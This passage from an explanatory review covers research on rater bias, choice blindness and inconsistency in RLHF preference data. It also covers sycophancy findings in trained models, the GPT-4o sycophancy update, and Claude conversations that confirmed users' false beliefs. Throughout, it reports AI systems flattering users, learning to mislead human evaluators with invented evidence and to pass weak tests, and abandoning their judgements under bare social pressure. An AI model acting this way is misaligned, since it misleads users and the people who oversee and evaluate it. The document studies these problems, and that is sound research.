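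These explanations could not have been accurate, because the feature people mentioned belonged to the photograph they hadn't chosen. If a company asks raters to justify their clicks, their explanations may be inaccurate in the same way and sound just as sincere. This makes them less reliable for checking whether a rater chose the reassuring answer because it was accurate or because it was comforting.

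The experiment doesn't show that people had no preference between the faces. They may have liked one slightly more and forgotten which, since little depended on the choice. A person who received the wrong scan results would presumably be more likely to notice.

### Coming to like what one has chosen

A choice may also change what a person likes. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household goods, let each choose one of two items to keep, and then asked for new ratings. The women tended to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The usual explanation was that people dislike having given up something good, so they persuade themselves that they chose well.

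Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this result would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a radio 5 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise, and an exact rating would be 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other. Suppose also that she chooses the one she likes more 80% of the time. If her second ratings are right on average, the chosen item will lead by one point in 80% of cases and trail by one point in 20%, for an average lead of 0.6. Her ratings spread apart after the choice because the choice gives information about a difference that the first ratings missed.

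Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before choosing. The second ratings still moved towards the items people later picked, although the choice could not have caused this because they had not yet made it.

Researchers have since used this order as a control and counted only the extra spread that appears when people choose after the first rating and before the second. In 2021, Hadar Enisman and colleagues combined 43 such experiments on about 2,200 people and found an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences, though by less than the classic experiments suggested.

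Choice blindness experiments provide a separate test because the experimenter, rather than the person's own taste, determines which face she thinks she chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who accepted a swapped photograph as their own choice were more likely to pick that face when they saw the pair again.

The reason for these changes is less certain. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues published a replication of a related classic experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. It involved 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Writing the essay changed people's opinions more than writing about something neutral did. The theory that people justify their choices to themselves predicts a larger change when people feel free to refuse, but the change was no larger. The experiment didn't test choices between household goods, but its result is a reason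 to be cautious about the usual explanation.

A rater's earlier choices may therefore partly shape her later ones. If she happened to pick a chatty answer on her first day and grew to like the style, her later picks would all seem to confirm a taste she acquired on the job.

### How large and how general the effects are

Across the first four experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, people correctly identified 78.1% of safe patterns and 69.8% of threatening ones. The answer "safe" was 78.1 / 30.2, or about 2.6 times, as likely when the pattern was safe as when it was threatening. The answer "threatening" was 69.8 / 21.9, or about 3.2 times, as likely when the pattern was threatening as when it was safe. An observer should trust unwelcome answers a little more than welcome ones, but both are useful evidence. The effect is much smaller than for the imaginary rater who turned half of her "serious"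 verdicts into "harmless" ones, so that her "harmless" verdicts favoured harmlessness by only 1.6 to 1. The difference was smaller still in the factory game, where Gesiarz and colleagues detected no difference in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers.

A small effect can still change the result of a close comparison. If 101 raters each have a 55% chance of picking the true answer to a hard question, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a shared wish lowers each rater's chance by 8 points, to 47%, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time. An 8-point drop is smaller than the one Engelmann and colleagues found in their second experiment, where people with £8 at stake were right 71.2% of the time when the correct answer meant no loss, but 60.3% when it meant a possible loss. On an easy question that raters get right 90% of the time, the same 8-point drop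 would hardly affect the majority.

The size of the effect also varies between people. When Engelmann and colleagues split each person's answers in half and measured wishful thinking in each half, the two measurements correlated at about 0.5. Most people showed some wishful thinking, but some consistently showed the opposite bias. Correcting everyone's answers by the average amount would make those people's answers less accurate.

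Differences between tasks are harder to deal with. The gap ranged from about 4 to 17 points under threat and reversed when people hoped for gains, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against using their figures to predict results elsewhere. Most of the people in these experiments were students or online workers, judging patterns that didn't matter to them outside the experiment. A company could reasonably measure a rater's bias on one set of medical questions and use it to correct her answers to similar ones, but it would have little basis for applying the same correction to her answers about money or politics.

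## Studies of human raters and of models trained on their feedback

Most people in those experiments judged patterns, factories or photographs. Researchers have also tested people on the work AI developers hire raters to do, comparing or scoring answers. They asked, among other things, whether raters have settled preferences at all. If a rater would have chosen the other answer an hour later, her choice is weak evidence of what she prefers, and even weaker evidence of her considered values.

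### Raters who missed a swap

Choice blindness, which psychologists first demonstrated with photographs of faces, also occurs when people compare answers from AI systems. For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the AI company Anthropic's public collection of people's choices between AI answers. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with the answer they had supposedly selected and were asked why it was better. On four of these pages per person, the answer was the one they had rejected.

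In 91% of these 200 swaps, the person's explanation did not mention that the page showed the answer they had not chosen. Of the 50 people, 39 missed all four swaps. One person had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed her the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how little people remembered, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person mentioned it in the written explanation. In about 35% of the swaps, people gave reasons that fitted the answer they had chosen, not the one on the screen. In another 36%, the reasons were too vague to match to either answer. People clearly defended the answer they had rejected in only 21% of the explanations.

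Wu treats undetected swaps as corrupting the training data. But the swaps came after people had chosen, so the recorded choices were still correct, and companies don't normally swap answers. Like the experiments with photographs, this experiment is better evidence that people's explanations of their choices can be unreliable.

Wu also found that participants picked the same answer as the original raters only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The choices may still carry some information, since two raters who each pick the more popular answer two-thirds of the time will also agree in 56% of cases (4/9 + 1/9). But a single choice between two such answers is weak evidence of what people in general prefer, and many datasets record only one choice per pair.

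### The same rater, asked twice

Different values can explain why two raters disagree, but not why one rater scores similar items differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI answers, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a request was, from 0 to 100. The team used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

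They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given inconsistent scores to identical answers to the same question, and sorted them into four types.

| Type of response | What produced it | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed while answering | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 |
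| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view that had not yet settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 1 |

The types call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, improving the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the task or screening raters where there are artifacts. They would use genuine preferences for training, even when people's preferences conflict.

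The sample is too small to show how common each type is, and it contains only inconsistent scores. A rater with a firm preference would have given similar scores both times and been left out, so the 25 non-attitudes don't imply that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. The sorting also relied heavily on what the answer was about. Every inconsistent score for a generic exchange counted as a non-attitude, but a rater might have scored a greeting relative to the other answers she had just seen.

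PluriHarms has no repeated items, so the team compared requests that differed in wording. For three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing, 71% of people's pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version that mentioned maximising power output. She may have taken the reworded version for an ordinary engineering question, in which case she misread it and her view of sabotage could be stable.

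### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only random error, it should not push scores in one direction.

Part of this may have less troubling explanations. If someone gives every request a score between 90 and 100, her two scores for the same request can never differ by 15 points, so she will look consistent however little thought she gives to each one. Raters who use the middle of the scale have more room to vary. This alone could make consistent raters appear stricter.

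Some verdicts would also change if a company removed raters at random. Suppose nine people judge a request, each with a 60% chance of calling it harmful. If four of them leave, the majority of the remaining five will differ from the original majority about 19% of the time. The study had different numbers of raters and less evenly divided requests, so this example does not account for its 18.6%. But such a figure is easier to interpret when it is reported with the result of removing raters at random.

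Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the raters' inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items, and it varied with wording and content. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits did not predict it well, so a company could not screen for it in advance. They argue that a better statistical model of noise would not solve the problem, because it would treat a response with no information about values as though it had a little. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in commercial training data, or whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

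Removing inconsistent ratings could also do harm. A person who is torn over whether a joke is offensive may give it 40 one day and 60 the next, and her ambivalence could be her considered view. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, object more generally to treating variation as error. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of items and plain mistakes accounted for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. They want developers to publish each rater's answers instead of a single combined label. This would also help researchers distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in a single rater's answers.

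A rater can also be perfectly consistent for reasons unrelated to the answers. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, but have not tested, that stressful working conditions may change what raters reward. They worry that people working under the same conditions would shift in the same direction, so averaging their ratings would preserve the shift. Averaging would also preserve the effect of a wish that raters share.

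### How bad labels change a reward model

Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu trained two small language models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on HH-RLHF after reversing a share of the choices at random. Wu measured how strongly each model had learned the preferences by the average difference between its scores for the chosen and rejected answers. This difference halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

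Accuracy, meaning how often the model gave the chosen answer the higher score, barely changed. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 4.5 points when 30% were.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains why these two measures can come apart. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives A a lead of log(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.2 points. If someone reverses one label in six at random, A wins in

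0.9 × 5/6 + 0.1 × 1/6 = 0.767

of the recorded comparisons, and its lead falls to about 1.2. The lead has nearly halved, but A is still ahead, so a test that asks only which answer scores higher detects no change. Random errors below 50% shrink a lead without reversing it, provided there are enough comparisons to learn from.

The size of the lead matters for training, because developers balance the reward against a penalty for drifting from the original model. Wu also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then checked the picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking fell as the share of wrong labels rose, and vanished at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Even then, the faulty model's own scores for its picks kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer watching only those scores would think the selection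 was working.

Errors concentrated in close calls did more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, almost nothing remained of what the model had learned, whereas reversing the 30% that were clearest left most of it intact. Wishful thinking should also affect close calls most, but it would reverse only some of them, and Wu reversed every pair in that group.

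These experiments used the original labels for testing, but a developer normally tests a reward model on further choices by the same kind of raters. If those raters share a wish, a model that has learned to favour what they wish for will predict their choices well and pass. To find the error, the developer needs answers whose truth has been established in another way.

### Whether raters prefer agreement to truth

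Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, made an early attempt to find out what raters reward. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater would prefer an answer, with the other features held fixed.

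No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

Agreeing with the user isn't a fault when the user is right, and this analysis did not separate out those cases. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated them in three datasets. They used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. On a set of test items, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of human experts about 92% of the time.

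The last two columns of the table show how much more often, in percentage points, the more agreeable answer was chosen than the less agreeable one. The moral claims include claims about relationships with other people.

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters in the role of users | 35.5% | 24.9% | 14.5 | 3.4 |
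| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing two systems' answers to their own questions | 28.4% | 19.8% | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 4.1 | −2.3 |

Leaving out the remaining cases, where the answers were equally agreeable, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. The results therefore weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like flattery.

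The figure of 23.4 is the exception. Chatbot Arena collected choices from the public on an open website, and these users may have cared more than recruited raters did about getting a particular answer. If so, wishes should have their largest effect there, which would fit the result on moral claims. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and the systems being compared. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different systems, and the more agreeable one may also have been better written. People may also have understood their job differently, as Coyne's distinction between raters' roles would suggest.

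### How a slight preference can grow in training

Training can enlarge even a preference as weak as 56% or 59%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a mathematical analysis by Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadé and Ariel Procaccia (2026) of when this happens. Roughly, training makes a model more sycophantic if, among the answers it would have given without that training, those that endorse the user's view have a higher average reward than the rest.

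A simple case shows the size of the effect. Write β for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the original model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is its score. If answers that agree with a user's mistake score g points more than answers that correct it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

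exp(g/β).

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, so that g is log(0.56 / 0.44), or 0.24, and the original model agrees with the mistake 20% of the time. Training raises the model's rate of agreement to 24% if β is 1, and to 74% if β is 0.1.

The same arithmetic can also favour true answers. If raters notice that the agreeing answer is false and lower its score by 0.5 points as a result, g is −0.26. With β at 0.1, training then cuts agreement from 20% to about 2%. Whether feedback makes a model more or less sycophantic can therefore depend on how often raters spot the error.

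This fits the mixed results Sharma and colleagues got when they studied training itself. They used the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023. When it picked the best of several answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often than before. But during reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to repeat a user's mistakes and to praise work the user said she liked. The assistant was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so human comparisons cannot have been the only cause.

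Raters who prefer something harmless, such as a warm tone, may also make a model less accurate, even if they never prefer a false answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite experiments by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher (2026), who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Convincing errors

Raters can also choose a false answer because it convinces them, without wanting it to be true. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they wrote or generated answers that corrected the misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. A reward model had selected the persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when an explanation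 was included, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the people who supposedly held the misconception. The results therefore show how well people can tell true answers from false ones, but provide little evidence about wishful thinking.

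In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training would make a model better at exploiting this weakness. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes to judge each program, and were paid more for judging correctly. People check code by trying a few simple tests. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded the programming model during training when its program passed the two easiest tests.

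After training, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the task and the reward, but the work was hardly more correct. When the reward came from people's judgements of similar answers, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. Some of the trained models' answers relied on invented or carefully selected evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In their article on ICLR Blogposts, they say they don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is plausible because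 a reward model can't distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct to raters. But the rise from 41% to 65% is poor evidence of how strong the effect is under ordinary training.

### People judging answers about their own lives

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues studied people who, unlike these raters, had much to gain from a particular answer. Participants considered conflicts with others, including some from their own lives, and got advice from a model that either took their side or was more critical. Those who got the flattering advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

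This is closer to the health rater's case than anything in the standard datasets. A person in a quarrel would like to hear that she was right, and she gives a higher rating to advice that supports her. A company that trained its assistant on those ratings would make it more flattering, even if users would rather mend their friendships than win an argument.

The ratings could still reflect what people value. Someone who is upset may want support more than a verdict, and may know the advice is one-sided. But people also became more certain they were right, which suggests they took the flattery as evidence. To find out whether people would stand by their ratings, researchers would need to ask them again after they had heard the other person's account or seen how the quarrel turned out.

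In a separate study, Cheng and colleagues looked for flattery in existing data. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Cheng's team found that preferred answers were significantly more flattering than rejected ones in four datasets, but the differences were small. The two results are compatible, because most comparisons in such datasets don't concern the rater's own life.

### AI judges in place of people

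Developers can use a language model instead of a person to compare the answers. The model has no symptoms of its own to worry about, so it lacks the most obvious reason to prefer good news. But it was trained on human writing, and often on human feedback too, so it may have picked up people's preference for good news.

Wu tried a version of the swap on 15 language models. Each model compared two answers and explained its choice. It then received a message that calmly described the other answer as its choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. The models could still read their earlier explanations, which made the false statement easy to notice. When they had given a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false statement significantly more often. For one of them, DeepSeek-R1, the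 rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. It can be reasonable to reconsider when someone disagrees, but the message contained no argument, so a model that switches this often is giving far too much weight to a bare opinion.

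A judge that only reads a finished conversation doesn't face such pressure. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven language models judged people's actions and opinions independently with how they judged them when replying to the person concerned. In their replies, all seven shifted towards agreement or avoided taking a stance. This is a reason to keep an AI judge separate from the conversation it judges, and to keep its instructions free of what the user or developer hopes to hear.

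Scoring instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring guides for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness guide rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and the social harmony guide rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong about a fact.

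They then trained a small model from Meta, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that followed these guides. For each of 20 qualities, they trained one version with a guide that favoured the quality and another with a guide that favoured its opposite. The first version agreed inappropriately with users more often in all 20 cases, averaging 39.9% of the time against 36.9%. The gap grew during training. The team had searched for qualities that would make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and 20 qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions. So a well-meaning guide can make a model more sycophantic, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

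### A shared direction for "good" and "true"

AI judges might also confuse liking a conclusion with believing it, as people do. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) looked for signs of this inside language models in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to some feature of the text.

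Lu and colleagues asked the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed various statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal. They used *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In a layer a little past the middle of the model, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation. A statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model supported the statement.

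Next they asked the model about facts unrelated to values, such as whether "a" comes before "b" in the alphabet. They found the main direction for these judgements too, and measured each statement's position along both directions. The two sets of positions had a correlation of 0.995.

That high correlation does not show that the two directions are similar. If the true statements form one tight cluster and the false ones another, the statements' positions along any two directions that separate the clusters will be highly correlated, even if the directions point quite different ways. Lu and colleagues say that the directions are not identical.

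The better evidence comes from changing the model's internal state while it works. If h is the list of numbers at some layer and V is the direction they found for values, they replaced h with

h + aV,

where a sets how far and which way to push. If the model handled facts and values separately, a push along the direction for values should have had little effect on its answers about facts. Instead, it changed them systematically. It also changed which word the model chose from pairs like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on its choice between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana".

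The push changed the model's reasoning as well as its answers. When Lu and colleagues pushed it towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that the claim was true. In a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when pushed towards "no" and their membership of the same group when pushed towards "yes". Lu and colleagues found similar effects in all eight models they tested, including larger models.

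This resembles a person who starts from a welcome conclusion and looks for reasons, but it is not evidence that the models want anything. The researchers pushed the models towards an answer, and nothing in the experiment gave them a reason to prefer it. To show something like wishful thinking, researchers would have to keep the evidence fixed, give the model a goal that one answer would serve, and find that its judgement of the facts moved towards that answer.

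The shared direction may simply represent agreement. In all of the main tasks, the model had to accept or reject something, such as a policy, a piece of good news or a statement about the alphabet. In one of the smaller models, positions along the direction matched the model's own answers better than they matched the truth, as one would expect if the direction represents what the model is inclined to endorse. Lu and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that the direction arises because truth, value and agreement occur together in human writing, and that later training on feedback may refine it.

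The result is still a reason for caution about AI judges. Coyne's advice to have accuracy and tone judged separately works best if the judgement of one doesn't affect the judgement of the other. If a model represents both partly as approval, asking it for two scores may not produce two independent judgements. Developers could test this by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in tone and checking whether its accuracy scores differ.

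### How much training still relies on human preferences

For mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model by rewarding answers that a program has checked, instead of relying on human preferences. Nobody's hopes can affect whether a proof is valid. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human comparisons may matter less as such methods spread, but maintain that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, where no program can check the answer. Xu and colleagues describe learning from human preferences as the standard method for aligning a model after its initial training.

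Both are statements by outside researchers, not measurements of what companies do. Mixing human and AI judgement is not new, since Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on people's judgements of helpfulness and an AI system's judgements of harmlessness. An AI judge may also depend on human preferences indirectly, through its training or the people who write its instructions.

Outsiders can say little about the raters. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, after 2022, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were or how those annotators were trained. Public datasets often don't show which choices came from the same person. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether a rater contradicts herself or whether she had reason to hope that an answer she judged was true.

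## Observations of AI systems and online platforms in use

Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, but people who use an AI assistant or a social network often have something at stake themselves. Companies record these users' clicks, their ratings and how long they stay. In three cases, such a record could be compared with a later or more considered standard. None of these standards quite matches a person's considered values, so each comparison needs careful interpretation.

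### An update that users liked in testing

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, safe, helpful and liked by users, among other things. The sycophantic update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included newer data and changes to the model's memory of users. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

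The company says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Changes that are harmless separately can still be harmful together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the original signals, and that two changes each shift the gap by 0.6 points in favour of flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 with both. If the model flattered 20% of the time before training and the penalty for drifting is weak (a β of 0.1 in the earlier formula), training cuts flattery to under 1% with one change but raises it to about 65% with both.

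Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's prepared evaluations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users of the old one. The small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

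The more considered standard in this case was mainly OpenAI's. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and after two days of monitoring the company judged that the model fell short of its expectations. Users' feedback contributed to that judgement, but the people who complained may not have been the ones who had approved of the model in testing, so the episode doesn't show that the same people changed their minds.

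If some users came to like a flattering model less over time, the praise may simply have lost its novelty. Praise may please someone the first few times and annoy her by the twentieth, even if she never held a false belief. An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. If a model pleases 99 users slightly and encourages one to stop taking her medicine, its average rating may well go up.

The thumbs-up signal's contribution is also uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI added that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The episode is good evidence that a model can pass a test of users' approval while behaving in ways its developer rejects, but it can't be used to estimate how often approval conflicts with considered values.

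In a post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help more with praise that people tire of than with false beliefs they continue to hold.

### Conversations that people rated highly

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such beliefs in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma, who then worked at Anthropic, also led the 2023 study of what raters reward. The 2026 paper calls a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. It defines values as deep principles that guide a person across situations, which is close to considered values.

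A transcript seldom reveals such principles, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as routine programming, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated three kinds of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. For instance, the potential for false belief counted as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion, and the potential for distorted value judgements counted as moderate if a user regularly asked Claude to decide what was right or wrong.

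To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on these three scales and four others. The model's rating matched that person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

The rates in the table come from the December conversations. The ratings come from a second sample of 563,612 conversations between October 2024 and November 2025 in which users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. "Signs it happened" means that something in the conversation suggested the person had adopted a false belief, or had made a judgement or taken an action that didn't fit their values.

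| What may be distorted | Severe potential | Signs it happened | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

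About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then returned to the conversation to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Anthropic says that users see such exchanges differently in the moment from how they experience them afterwards.

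The ratings are weaker evidence of that gap than they seem. The team used regret as one of the signs of a distorted action, so this group was almost certain to have low ratings. Suppose 1,000 people send messages that Claude drafted, and 900 of the messages go well. If 50 of the 100 disappointed senders come back to complain and nobody else mentions the result, everyone who reports back regrets sending the message, even though most of the 1,000 senders had no reason to. The team did not follow people after the conversation ended, so it could also have missed people who regretted a message and never said so.

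The low ratings for value judgements deserve even less weight. The team could not find a confirmed example to test that classifier on, so the conversations it flagged may not have been the kind it was meant to detect.

Timing could explain part of the high ratings for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. These conversations became more common between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share of all rated conversations that got a thumbs-up rose from 76% to 84%. If they were three times as common from May 2025 onwards as before, and users rated them like any other conversation from the same month, about 81% would get a thumbs-up, compared with 79.8% of the whole sample. Sharma and colleagues compared them with the whole sample, so a gap of about one percentage point could come from timing alone. They did check whether the subject of the conversation explained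 the result, and found the same pattern across subjects.

Users may also have been rating Claude's tone. Anthropic later let a group at Oxford study data on conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic (2026) reports the group's early results. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. This doesn't show which came first, since Claude may be warmer to cheerful people. But if warmth raises ratings, a warm reply that confirms a false belief could get a thumbs-up for its warmth.

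Some people may want to be told what to do. In one of the test conversations that Sharma and colleagues invented, a tired user with a deadline hasn't eaten and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop and eat. Another gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The researchers' grading model classified the first reply as disempowering, and a reward model at Anthropic scored it higher than the second. A person could well endorse a preference for the first reply after reflection, since being told to eat is unlikely to threaten their values. The researchers acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

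That reward model did not favour such replies in general. The team used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers in each of 360 invented conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and the share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Replies that users rate highly may therefore not be rewarded as strongly in training, though the reward model also did little to discourage disempowering replies in this test.

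The conversations about false beliefs are the most relevant to wishful thinking. The false idea more often came from the user, who asked Claude to confirm it and built on it once Claude did. Claude seldom invented one itself. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Evidence about this is usually ambiguous, so someone who hopes an ex-partner still loves her can find a sign of it in almost any message.

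Some of these beliefs were unpleasant. Some users asked Claude whether they were crazy to believe that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. A person in that position presumably doesn't want to be persecuted, but she may badly want to hear that she isn't imagining it. Considering only whether the belief is pleasant would miss that motive.

People who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated the conversations highly, and most expressed no regret. Later approval is not independent evidence that a conversation was good if it comes from the same false belief. For example, someone who ended a friendship because Claude agreed that her friend was plotting against her may be grateful for the warning for years.

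### A feed that held attention

Twitter (now X) has an algorithmic feed that ranks tweets by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply to a tweet, repost it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this feed with what users said they wanted to see.

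In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, answering yes, no or indifferent.

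The researchers compared the two sets to estimate what the algorithm added to people's own choices of whom to follow. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. A positive number means more in the algorithm's feed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
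| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
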